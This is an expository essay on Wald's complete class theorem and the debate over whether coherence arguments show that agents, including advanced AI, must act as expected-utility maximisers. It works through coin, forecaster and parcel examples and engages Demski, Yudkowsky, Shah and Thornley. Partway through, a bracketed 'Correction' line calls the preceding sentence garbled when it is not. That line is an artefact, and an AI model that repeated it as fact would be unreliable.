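# From Wald's complete class theorem to claims about agents in general

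## What does Wald's theorem prove, and what is it said to prove about agents?

The complete class theorem is a result in statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of how to act on uncertain evidence. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, published its central versions in 1947. The theorem concerns rules for turning observations into actions. A rule is wasteful if another rule does at least as well however the world turns out to be, and better in at least one case. Wald showed that, under stated conditions, every rule that is not wasteful is the best rule on average for some assignment of probabilities to the ways the world might be. This is interesting because the definition of a wasteful rule doesn't involve any such probabilities.

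Wald was building one theory to cover tests, estimates and the design of experiments, and he wanted to know how far a statistician could narrow the choice of rule before judging which hypotheses were likely. He was not trying to persuade statisticians to hold prior beliefs. His answer was a *complete class*, a set of rules such that, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. A statistician who has such a set can ignore all other rules. Writers on rationality and artificial intelligence later drew a much broader lesson, that any agent, human or machine, that avoids wasteful behaviour acts as if it were a Bayesian who weighed the possibilities by probability and picked whatever did best on average.

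### One toss of a coin

A coin's chance of landing heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. An agent sees one toss and must then guess which. It loses 1 if it guesses wrong and nothing if it guesses right.

The two biases are the *states*. A state is one full hypothesis about how the world is, fixed before the agent acts. The result of the toss is the *observation*, and the bias the agent names is its *action*. The *loss function* assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and lower numbers are better. A *policy*, which statisticians call a decision rule, gives an action for every possible observation. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies, not yet counting those that use a random device.

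The *risk* of a policy in a given state is its expected loss there, so every policy in this problem has two risks. Under the policy of matching the toss, the agent names 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. If the true bias is 1/4, the agent is wrong when the coin lands heads, which happens a quarter of the time, so the risk is 1/4. The same calculation gives 1/4 in the other state.

| Policy | Risk if the bias is 1/4 | Risk if the bias is 3/4 | Prior weights on 1/4 for which it is best |
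|---|---|---|---|
| Always name 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 or more |
| Always name 3/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 or less |
| Match the toss | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Oppose the toss | 3/4 | 3/4 | none |

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Matching the toss dominates opposing it, but it does not dominate always naming 1/4, which has the lower risk when the bias is 1/4. So three of the four policies are undominated, and dominance alone gives no reason to choose among them.

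The last column uses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the states that the agent holds before any observation. Write p for the prior probability of bias 1/4. The average risks are then 1 − p for always naming 1/4, p for always naming 3/4, 1/4 for matching and 3/4 for opposing. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior if no available policy has a lower average risk, and comparing these four numbers gives the ranges in the table. An agent that updated on the toss by Bayes' rule would make the same choices. With p = 0.6, a head raises the probability of bias 3/4 from 0.4 to 2/3, so the agent matches the toss. With p = 0.8, bias 1/4 is still more likely after a head, with probability 4/7, so the agent names 1/4 whatever it sees.

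The agent may also *mix* policies by choosing among them at random, which averages their risks. An even mix of "always 1/4" and "match" has risks of 1/8 and 5/8. No policy dominates this mixture, and it is Bayes-optimal for exactly one prior, p = 3/4. An even mix of "always 1/4" and "always 3/4" has risks of 1/2 and 1/2, and "match" dominates it.

### The finite theorem

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state the theorem exactly for problems with finitely many states and finite losses. It has two halves:

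1. Every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for at least one prior.
2. Every policy that is Bayes-optimal for a prior with positive weight on every state is undominated.

The argument for (1) plots each policy as a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. Because the agent can mix policies, the available points fill a shape without dents; for the coin, it is a four-sided figure with the four policies at its corners. The region below and to the left of an undominated policy's point, including the region's edges, contains no other available point, because a policy there would dominate it. Two dent-free regions that do not overlap have a straight line between them, so some line passes through the undominated policy's point with all the available points on one side and the whole lower-left region on the other. The line cannot slope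 upwards, or it would cut through the lower-left region. Its points therefore all have the same weighted sum of the two risks, with neither weight negative. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a prior. No available point lies on the lower side of the line, so no available policy has a lower average risk under that prior.

With more than two states, a plane replaces the line, and *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives that general version. In the coin problem, the edge joining "always 1/4" to "match" has the slope that corresponds to p = 3/4, so mixtures along it are best only for that prior. Lines of many slopes fit at the "match" corner, so "match" is best for every p from 1/4 to 3/4.

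Statement (2) can be proved without geometry. If another policy dominated the Bayes-optimal policy, its risk would be no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Since every state has positive weight, its average risk would also be lower, so the original policy would not have been Bayes-optimal.

We can get a complete class from this by taking any dominated policy and choosing, from the policies that do at least as well in every state, one with the smallest total risk. No policy dominates the chosen one, since a dominating policy would have a smaller total, so by (1) it is Bayes-optimal. This step assumes that a smallest total exists. Duanmu and Roy give a problem in which it does not. There is one state, the actions are the numbers above 0 and up to 1, and the loss is the number chosen. Choosing c is always worse than choosing c/2, so every policy is dominated and none is Bayes-optimal.

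### Priors that give some states no weight

A policy can be Bayes-optimal for some prior and still be dominated, so the two halves can't be combined into the claim that a policy is undominated if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Suppose the coin instead either never lands heads or lands heads with chance 3/4. An agent that always names 0 has a risk of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. An agent that matches the toss has risks of 0 and 1/4, so matching dominates. But a prior with all its weight on "never heads" puts no weight on the only state in which the two policies differ. Both have an average risk of 0 under that prior, so always naming 0 is Bayes-optimal for it.

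If the prior must put positive weight on every state, every Bayes-optimal rule is undominated, but an undominated rule may not be Bayes-optimal for any such prior. Suppose a forecaster must name the chance x that a coin shows heads, and is scored by squared error. The loss is x² if the coin shows tails and (1 − x)² if it shows heads. Always saying 0 is undominated, because every other forecast, mixed or not, does worse when the coin shows tails. With prior weight q on heads, the average loss is (1 − q)x² + q(1 − x)², which is smallest at x = q, so saying 0 is Bayes-optimal only when q = 0. In the picture, the boundary of the available points becomes vertical at the forecaster's point, and the only line that fits there is vertical, which corresponds to zero weight on heads.

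The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2018) first wrote in *Complete Class* that a policy is undominated exactly when it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that is positive everywhere. After a reader replied with the squared-error forecaster as a counterexample, Demski conceded the point and changed the wording to "some prior", which gives the other false equivalence. He guessed that the original might still hold if there were finitely many actions.

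The guess was right, and the mathematics behind it dates from 1953, when Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved that every undominated point is at least a limit of points that are best for positive weights. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies the same geometry in welfare economics, with people in place of states, and explains why taking limits adds no new points when the shape has flat sides. For any set of positive weights, the best points make up a corner, an edge or a whole side. There are only finitely many of these, and each contains its own border, so a limit of such points is again such a point. When states, observations and actions are all finite, there are finitely many unmixed policies, so the shape has flat sides and a policy is undominated if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that is positive everywhere. For instance,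 if the forecaster may name only multiples of 0.1, always saying 0 is Bayes-optimal for every prior weight on heads up to 1/20.

Che and colleagues proved an exact but clumsier characterisation that holds outside the all-finite case. A point is undominated if and only if it survives some finite series of rounds. Each round keeps only the points with the best weighted average. Some weights may be zero in the early rounds, but all must be positive in the last. The forecaster who says 0 survives because a round with no weight on heads eliminates everyone else. The agent who names 0 for the altered coin ties with the toss-matcher while one state has zero weight, then loses once both have positive weight.

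The zero weights matter little to an argument that undominated agents have *a* prior, but they matter a good deal when someone wants to infer that an agent takes every possibility seriously, or to exhibit a prior for a policy as proof that the policy is undominated.

### Wald's own conditions

Wald also proved results for infinite sets. In one that Duanmu and Roy summarise, the states can fill a closed and bounded region of Euclidean space. Losses and the probabilities of observations must vary continuously with the state, the actions must satisfy a similar compactness condition, and each prior must have a unique Bayes-optimal policy. Then every Bayes-optimal policy is undominated, and together these policies form an *essentially complete class*, meaning that for every policy, some Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well in every state. Wald also proved a version for sequential problems,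 in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to continue. The proofs treat the problem as a game between the statistician and nature. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes the idea as approximating this game by finite ones. Wald and Wolfowitz treated the finite case separately in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951).

Without these conditions, an undominated policy need not be Bayes-optimal. Suppose an agent sees an unknown number plus normally distributed noise of variance 1 and must estimate the number under squared error. Reporting what it sees has a risk of 1 in every state, and no policy dominates it, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. Under a normal prior centred on zero with variance K, for example, the best policy multiplies the observation by K/(K + 1), and its average risk is also K/(K + 1), which is less than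 1. As K grows, this policy approaches plain reporting and its average risk approaches 1, so plain reporting is a limit of Bayes-optimal policies. Being such a limit does not guarantee that a policy is undominated. With three or more unknown numbers to estimate at once, plain reporting is still a limit of Bayes-optimal policies, but it is dominated by the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the observations towards zero. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) recount this result in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*.

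The James–Stein case also shows that a policy can look respectable and still be dominated. Polson and Zantedeschi give a simpler example. A forecaster who uses the observed frequency of heads to predict the next toss will give heads a probability of zero if every toss so far has been tails. Logarithmic loss is infinite when an event occurs that the forecaster gave zero probability, so the forecaster's risk is infinite for every bias strictly between 0 and 1. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count before taking the frequency makes the risk finite for all of those biases.

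For AI systems, one could try to avoid infinite sets altogether. In *On Experiments*, van Rooyen (2025) defends restricting the theory to finite sets by arguing that a digital computer manipulates finitely many states. This helps with a program's actions and observations, but less clearly with its hypotheses about the outside world. Van Rooyen nevertheless expects a finite set to approximate the relevant objects well enough.

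### From policies to agents

The general claim is that if no available policy dominates an agent's policy, the agent *acts as if Bayesian*. An agent acts as if Bayesian when the policy it chooses is Bayes-optimal for at least one prior, whatever goes on inside the agent.

Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Most of that essay consists of small examples in which someone with inconsistent preferences or odds pays and gets nothing in return. Yudkowsky calls Wald's theorem "the real argument you're looking for" on why anyone should weigh outcomes by probabilities at all, but admits that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He paraphrases it as saying that any policy for acting on observations either corresponds to Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly dominated by a Bayesian policy. This is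 correct for finite problems. He then goes further and proposes probabilities, utilities and expected utility as the obvious candidate for how a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would look to human observers. He offers this as an interim answer that holds "by default and barring special cases", and says the machine need fit the description only approximately.

Others state the claim with fewer hedges. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a critique of this whole family of arguments, collects statements of it, including one that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or throws away resources. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, reports that the idea circulates more or less implicitly, and words it as the claim that, under very few modelling assumptions, any agent playing a game does best to act as a Bayesian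 utility maximiser and could become strictly better off by turning into one. Some readers of the 2023 critique had called the disputed result a trivial corollary of the complete class theorem, but the follow-up describes being unable to tell exactly which claim they meant. Strong phrasing also appears outside online forums. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi write that undominated models "must be Bayesian", though they attach conditions and add that checking whether a given policy is undominated is difficult in practice.

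A commenter on Demski's post objected that the theorem shows only that one can rationalise an undominated policy as the product of some prior, not that any prior produced it. Demski basically agreed. In the coin example, an agent that matches the toss out of habit is Bayes-optimal for every prior weight from 1/4 to 3/4, but may hold none of them. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the bias is 1/4 but always names 3/4 is also undominated, since the prior that fits its policy need not match its beliefs.

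Demski nevertheless thinks this is the best foundation available for Bayesian decision theory, and prefers it to two older arguments. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a coin lands heads, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it lands tails, spends $1.20 to get a dollar back. A *money pump* exploits circular preferences in the same way, by charging the agent a little for each swap around the loop. Demski grants that both arguments are useful in practice, but objects that they fault an agent's real decisions because of what would happen in hypothetical games involving money. Belief is not the same thing as willingness to bet, and an agent that will never be offered such bets has no reason, in terms of consequences, to care about them. Demski says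 the complete class argument exposes irrationality by helping the agent, while the older arguments do so by exploiting it. The complete class argument considers only the problem the agent actually faces, and compares the agent's policy with another available policy that would have served it at least as well in every state.

That seems a fair description of the proof's structure, provided the agent faces a problem of the right form.

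[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "That is a fair description of the proof's structure, provided the agent really does face a problem of the right form."]

Demski also wants to do without the chances of heads and tails that the coin example assumes, since an argument for using probabilities should not begin by assuming them. Demski therefore makes the toss part of the state, which gives the coin problem four states, one for each combination of bias and result. Demski calls this an easy change that loses no expressive power, but it weakens dominance. Each observation is now compatible with two states, and each answer is right in exactly one of them, so every policy is wrong in exactly two of the four states. If the states have equal weights, all the policies tie. Opposing the toss is then Bayes-optimal for a prior that is positive everywhere, and so it is undominated.

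### What the claim assumes

To pass from the finite theorem to a claim about agents in general, one needs at least the following:

- The agent has a loss function, a fixed number for each pair of state and action. (Critics dispute whether an agent must have preferences complete enough to supply one.)
- The agent can mix, and it cares only about the averaged risk of a mixture.
- The agent chooses a whole policy once, for a single decision problem.
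- Avoiding dominance across all the listed states is a standard the agent has reason to meet.
- Someone can list the states in advance, along with the chance of each observation in each state, and the true state is on the list.
- The state does not depend on which policy the agent adopts.

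## Where does the loss function come from?

In a statistical problem, whoever sets the problem also chooses the loss function, such as a loss of 1 when the coin-guesser is wrong. An agent in the world doesn't come with a specified loss function. Either the loss is a fact about the agent, which someone has to work out from the agent's preferences, or the person describing the agent chooses it. Both options cause trouble for the general claim. If the describer may choose any loss at all, every policy is admissible under some choice of loss. If the loss has to be a fact about the agent, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences have a good deal of structure, and critics say that this structure is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

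### A loss chosen after the fact

Leaving mixtures aside, opposing the toss was the only dominated policy in the coin problem. Suppose an observer wants to defend an agent that does this. The easiest way is to say that the agent's loss is constant. Then every policy has the same risk in every state, no policy dominates another, and every policy is Bayes-optimal for every prior.

Less blatant choices work too. If the agent loses 1 for a right answer, opposing the toss has a risk of 1/4 in both states and is undominated, just as matching was before. Or the observer can set the loss to 0 when the agent opposes the toss and 1 when it doesn't. Opposing then has zero risk in both states and dominates everything else. This loss depends on the observation as well as on the state and the action, but the observer can avoid this by counting the toss as part of the state, as Demski does.

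In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah shows how to construct a payoff function that any given deterministic policy maximises. Assign a payoff of 1 to an action if the policy would take it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that behaves differently earns less. Shah is arguing against the inference that a very capable AI, because it won't make exploitable mistakes, will pursue some goal in the world, with all the dangers that a slightly wrong goal would bring. He grants that such a system would look coherent to people, because it could notice any failure that they could. But if every policy maximises some payoff, looking like a maximiser is compatible with any behaviour.

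Wald's theorem fixes the loss first and then shows that every undominated policy has a matching prior, which is a substantial result. If the loss can also be chosen to fit the policy, the claim is trivially true of every policy, even a rock's. Shah's objection therefore doesn't apply to the theorem, but it does undermine any argument that an agent must be a maximiser in some interesting sense because it avoids dominated behaviour, when nobody has specified its loss.

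Katja Grace replied to Shah in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She illustrates Shah's point with a creature that just twitches, which maximises expected utility for a suitable utility function. She argues that coherence arguments nevertheless push agents towards having goals. That seems plausible for an agent that already cares about several things and handles them clumsily, since it can gain from becoming more consistent. It is harder to see what would push the twitching creature towards goals. Other defenders of coherence arguments say that if developers train a system by grading the outcomes it brings about, they will weed out policies that run in circles, even if some odd utility function would have justified them. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the developers' choice of what to grade, so the resulting loss function comes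 from them.

### Preferences that leave gaps

The obvious remedy is to derive the loss function from the agent's preferences before looking at its policy. A loss function assigns a single number to every action in a given state, so for any two actions, either one is better or they are equally good. The agent's preferences must therefore compare every pair of options in one of these ways, a property economists call *completeness*.

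The theorem requires the agent's preferences to be complete within each state but not across states, because dominance never compares a loss in one state with a loss in another. Doubling all the losses in one state therefore doesn't change which policies are undominated, which bears on whether an agent's prior is unique. In the coin problem, dominance alone doesn't rank "always name 1/4" against "match the toss", and the agent may have no view about which is better. The theorem shows that if an agent avoids dominated policies, it chooses as though its preferences were also complete across states.

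The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the part about completeness within each state. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer either pot once it contains an eleventh. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to one of the options. Having to choose doesn't show that the person has a preference, because people can choose arbitrarily across a gap, just as they can when they are indifferent.

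One can't fill a gap in an agent's preferences by giving both options the same utility. *Why Not Subagents?* shows this with an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

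### Thornley and Yudkowsky on the theorem

Thornley writes in his essay that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances, so it can't show that agents without complete preferences will pursue dominated strategies.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would supply the missing part himself. For transitivity, he used the usual money pump, which charges an agent with circular preferences a penny for each swap. For completeness, whenever the agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete such a circle, and he didn't expect the agent to object. He said that this, combined with the complete class theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem, and that Thornley's title was therefore false.

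Thornley answered that the penny argument rules out only circles of strict preference. Representing an agent by a utility function requires more. The pizza preferences, for instance, contain no circle, but no utility function fits them. He also denied that a gap makes an agent exploitable, and this was the larger part of the disagreement.

The pump that is supposed to exploit a gap comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent starts with the egg, A, and may swap it for the album, B. If it does, it may then swap B for A−, the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up with A− when it could have kept A. But its preferences don't force it to make both. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that had given up A would keep B.

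The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can take X now, or go on and choose between Y and Z. It will go on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X, because otherwise it would foresee the result and take X. Suppose the rule then forbids Y because Y is worse than X, leaving Z. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X, by transitivity. Both Y and Z would then be worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on.

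Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, and asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that steers the future, isn't viewable as Bayesian and isn't dominated. One could say of a rock, he remarked, that the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong comparison, since one can describe it as indifferent between all options, and so as having complete preferences. He offered the agent with options A, A− and B, as powerful as anyone likes, and set out where the proof would break down:

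1. Without completeness, there is no real-valued utility function.
2. Without such a function, one can't represent a policy by a list of real numbers.
3. Without the list, there is no equation for a plane between the available policies and those that would dominate the agent's policy.
4. Without the plane, there is no prior.

Yudkowsky asked what the agent would do, given particular observations, that was incoherent but not dominated. One commenter asked what "incoherent" meant, because the argument would be circular if it just meant "not maximising expected utility". Yudkowsky also pointed out that agents are dominated when they pass up free money, as well as when someone pumps money out of them. Another commenter asked how that applied to Thornley's agent, noting that having no preference between an apple and a banana doesn't mean refusing to swap the apple for a banana and $10,000.

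Thornley's rule, as worded, lets an agent pass up free money. Suppose the agent holds the egg and may swap it for the album, and may then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley uses this case against John Wentworth's rule, under which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. That agent refuses the first swap and misses the dollar. But Thornley's rule allows the same refusal, because at the first choice the agent has not yet turned anything down. To rule this out, the agent must compare whole plans at the outset and reject any plan whose result is strictly worse than that of another available plan. This repair keeps the intent of his proposal and brings the agent much closer to Wald's setting, in which the agent also picks a whole policy once.

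The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, made a different objection, that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still get. Once the agent holds the album and can swap it for A−, it can no longer get the original egg, so in his view it shouldn't matter that the agent could have kept it. Thornley was prepared to grant this as a view about rationality, but he was writing about what advanced artificial agents will do, and an agent might follow the rule simply because it works.

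Others doubted that incomplete preferences would occur in practice. Oliver Habryka found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of an intelligent, economically useful system without it. David Johnston suggested a system that would need a hundred times as much thought to fill some gaps in its preferences, and would end up with circular preferences if it filled them arbitrarily. This is a decent reason to expect gaps in agents with limited computing power, though it doesn't show that the gaps would be common or large.

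In a parallel exchange, Shah and Thornley came to agree that if an agent has complete preferences and doesn't pursue dominated strategies, one can represent it as maximising expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by leaving out the completeness condition.

### An agent with several losses

Steps 1 and 2 of Thornley's breakdown can be tested with an agent that has several losses instead of one and won't trade them off. It has preferential gaps, because it prefers one result to another only if the first is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. The owner of the egg might care about wealth and family mementos in this way, so adding a dollar to the egg would not settle the choice.

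A policy now has one risk for each pair of state and loss, so two states and two losses give four risks. A policy is undominated if no available policy does at least as well on all four and better on at least one. If the agent can mix policies, the separating argument still works, in four dimensions instead of two. For any undominated policy, it gives each pair a weight, with none negative and at least one positive, such that no available policy has a lower weighted total of the four risks than the undominated one.

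Step 2 therefore fails for gaps of this kind. The proof only needs a list of numbers to describe each policy, and that list exists even though no single number describes a result. The proof would still not cover an incomplete preference that doesn't come from any such list of losses, so Thornley's objection stands in that case.

With one loss, the weights form a prior. With several, the weights do not in general factor into the probability of the state times the importance of the loss. Such a factorization would give the agent a prior and a fixed exchange rate between its losses.

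Suppose an agent delivers parcels and cares about delay, in hours, and damage, in scratches. The agent can see whether the weather is dry or wet, and three roads are open either way. The slow road causes a two-hour delay and no scratches. The rough road causes no delay and two scratches. The middle road causes a half-hour delay and, on average, half a scratch. One policy is to take the slow road when it's dry and the rough road when it's wet.

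| | Delay if dry | Damage if dry | Delay if wet | Damage if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow if dry, rough if wet | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always slow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always rough | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One set of weights that fits the first policy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first policy is undominated. Only the slow road avoids all damage in dry weather, and only the rough road avoids all delay in wet weather, so any change raises one of its zeros. Its total is 0.4 with the weights in the last row. Always taking the middle road gives 0.5, always taking the slow road or always the rough road gives 1, and no other unmixed policy gets below 0.45. A mixture's total is an average of the totals of the unmixed policies in it, so no mixture gets below 0.4.

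Weights that fit the policy can split in the desired way only if they give one kind of weather no weight at all, in which case the choice made in that weather doesn't matter. In dry weather, the slow road beats the middle road only if a scratch counts for at least three times as much as an hour. In wet weather, the rough road beats the middle road only if an hour counts for at least three times as much as a scratch, and no fixed exchange rate meets both conditions.

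This gives Yudkowsky's side some support. The weights in the table are equivalent to a prior of 1/2 on each kind of weather and a loss of 0.2 per hour and 0.8 per scratch when it's dry, and the reverse when it's wet. The policy is Bayes-optimal for that prior and loss. An agent can therefore have gaps in its preferences, avoid dominated policies, and still act as if it were minimising one expected loss. Shah's complaint that such results are empty doesn't apply here, because the constructed loss has to be a weighted sum of losses the agent really has. For example, no positive weights would make it optimal to choose a fourth road that takes two hours and leaves two scratches.

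However, the loss comes from the policy, not from the agent's preferences. Nothing in those preferences makes scratches worse in dry weather. If the agent faced the same problem again and took the middle road throughout, that policy would also be undominated, but it would fit different weights. Someone who used the first set of weights to predict the second choice would be wrong. So it would be misleading to say that avoiding dominance has turned the agent into an expected utility maximiser, at least in the ordinary sense of an agent that values delay and damage at stable rates.

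One reader raised a similar issue in reply to Thornley, asking whether his rule in effect makes an agent's preferences complete, since an agent that has given up A for B will no longer swap B for A−. Thornley answered that this happens only once the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter guessed that such an agent behaves as though it picked a utility function at random before each game and then stuck to it. For several losses and a single choice of policy, the separating argument shows that this guess is nearly right, except that the utility function may have to depend on the state.

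The argument changes if the agent already has a prior. Say it gives each kind of weather a probability of 1/2 and cares only about the expected amounts of delay and damage. The policy in the first row then averages one hour of delay and one scratch. Always taking the middle road averages half an hour and half a scratch, which is better on both counts. The first-row policy can be improved on both counts under any prior that gives both kinds of weather some probability. The agent can sometimes take the middle road instead of the slow road when it's dry, and instead of the rough road when it's wet. If the two switches are equally likely overall, the expected delay and the expected damage both fall.

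An agent that averages first has only two numbers to consider for each policy, and the separating argument gives each a weight, which sets a fixed exchange rate between them. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the agent has a prior before the argument starts. If an agent with several losses already has a prior, avoiding dominated policies pushes it towards behaving as though it traded those losses off at a constant rate. But Wald's theorem was attractive as a foundation because it was supposed to produce the prior.

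Demski's *Complete Class* uses the same mathematics for groups, with people in place of states. If no alternative would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the group's choice maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This closely resembles a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Demski also describes a version by Andrew Critch in which the members hold different beliefs. As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the members whose predictions were right. The parcel agent shows the same effect. Before it sees the weather, delay and damage each have a total weight of 0.5. Once it sees that the day is dry, damage has a weight of 0.8. An observer who assumed fixed values would think the agent had changed its mind about what matters, although it had only observed the weather.

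### Deriving the loss from something weaker

Wald's theorem needs more than a ranking of outcomes, even a complete one, because it has to compare mixtures of them. An agent that ranks gold above silver and silver above bronze could still prefer either silver or a coin toss between gold and bronze. Demski therefore tries to derive numerical losses from preferences. The first version of his argument starts with a preference ordering in each state and applies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about preferences over lotteries. If these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy a condition called independence, then expected utility represents them. This gives the loss in each state that Wald's argument requires.

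Demski then tries to weaken the conditions by making the coins explicit, splitting each state in two according to how the coin lands. Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z. The first gamble is now a policy that gives X on heads and Z on tails, and the second is a policy that gives Y on heads and Z on tails. The policies are equally good on tails and the first is better on heads, so the first dominates. Independence then follows from avoiding dominated policies. This assumes that the agent's preference for X over Y doesn't depend on what it would have received on tails, which is roughly what people who reject independence deny.

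For continuity, Demski uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato that allows infinite utilities, so some goods can outrank any amount of others. Mixtures no longer have to be described with probabilities either, because the coins replace them. He presented this as a sketch, with a detailed version still to come. If the derivation works, it removes many of the loss function's assumptions, but it still starts from an ordering of the options in each state. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album has no such ordering, so the derivation doesn't answer Thornley.

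Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought he should have used Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem instead. Savage starts with preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. He imposes conditions on these preferences and derives from them a probability for each set of states and a utility for each outcome. Savage's theorem is clearly the better account of where the numbers come from, because the complete class theorem assumes numerical losses and usually numerical chances for each observation.

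Savage's theorem needs stronger assumptions about preference than Wald's. Savage requires a complete ranking of *all* acts, including ones that no agent will ever face, whereas Wald needs completeness only within a state. Savage's agent must also rank outcomes the same way in every state that matters to its choices, which excludes an agent that strictly prefers the slow road's result in dry weather and the rough road's in wet weather. And as Thornley points out, the theorem does not involve dominance. Avoiding dominance is therefore a reason to satisfy Savage's conditions only if a separate argument shows that an agent that violates them will be dominated.

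A more recent attempt does without preferences. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, published in April 2026, criticises the complete class theorem for starting with agents that already have a utility function. It begins with behaviour. An agent faces a *scenario*, a list of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, with one lottery for each action. It responds with an action, possibly chosen at random. The theorem has two axioms:

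1. *Consequentialism.* The agent's response depends only on the list of lotteries. Any such dependence will do, including always taking the first action.
2. *Reflective stability.* Suppose the agent must choose a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios with known probabilities. If some available successor would produce the same chances of each outcome as the agent itself in every scenario, the agent's choice must lead to the same overall chances as picking that successor.

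The second axiom is stricter than it looks. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album might take whichever is listed first. The two orders are equally likely, so if the agent made the choice itself, it would get the egg half the time. One possible successor behaves the same way, and another always takes the egg. If the egg-taker is first on the list of successors, the agent picks it by the same rule and is certain to get the egg. So the agent is not reflectively stable.

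The proof again uses a separating plane. Suppose the agent could move away from its chosen lottery in some direction in one scenario, and in the opposite direction in another. Then we can construct two succession problems that give the agent identical lists but in which stability requires different choices. This is a contradiction, because the first axiom requires the agent to respond to both in the same way. All the moves the agent could have made therefore lie on one side of a plane. The slope of this plane gives utilities for outcomes, whereas in Wald's proof it gives probabilities for states.

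The agent therefore maximises one expected utility, breaks any ties with a second, breaks the remaining ties with a third, and so on until only one lottery is left. Conversely, every agent of this kind satisfies the second axiom. A constant utility function can't account for arbitrary behaviour, because arbitrary behaviour isn't stable. Shah's recipe also fails, because the theorem covers every possible scenario. Any action must therefore be able to lead to any outcome, which rules out outcomes that record which action the agent took.

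This is a better answer to the emptiness objection than anything in Wald's theorem, but it solves a different problem. It takes the lotteries, and therefore the agent's probabilities, as given, and derives a utility function but not a prior. One could perhaps apply it within each state, using coins for the lotteries, and then apply Wald's argument across the states, but the utilities might still differ from state to state, as they did for the parcel agent. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* also expresses the hope that something similar holds when a mind chooses among its own thoughts, as if each thought were a successor. It concedes that the match is poor, partly because real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves.

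For agents with preference gaps, the two axioms replace completeness as the argument's assumptions. The agent that picks the egg-taker is unstable, but it isn't dominated, because it doesn't regard the egg as worse than an even chance of egg or album. Thornley's agent violates the first axiom because its choice depends on more than the lotteries available to it. It will trade the album for the egg minus a dollar if those are the only options it has ever had, but it will refuse if it has already given up the egg.

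## Must the agent be able to randomise?

Even with a loss function specified for every state, Wald's argument still requires the agent to randomise between policies. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state, and randomising makes the set of achievable points convex. Without randomising, the agent may have only a few scattered points, and the separating line that supplies the prior may not exist.

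*Complete Class* illustrates this with an example that uses payoffs, so higher is better. There are two states and no observations. A safe action yields 2 in both states. Action L yields 1 in the first state and 10 in the second, and action R yields 10 in the first and 1 in the second.

Neither L nor R dominates the safe action, since each pays only 1 in one of the states. But the safe action isn't best for any prior. In each state the payoffs of L and R add up to 11, so their averages under any prior do too. At least one of those averages is therefore 5.5 or more, while the safe action's average is 2.

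If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between L and R, its average payoff is 5.5 in each state, so tossing the coin dominates the safe action. The coin can also be biased. If the agent picks R with probability w, its average payoffs in the two states are 1 + 9w and 10 − 9w, and the mixture dominates the safe action for every w from 1/9 to 8/9.

### An agent without a coin

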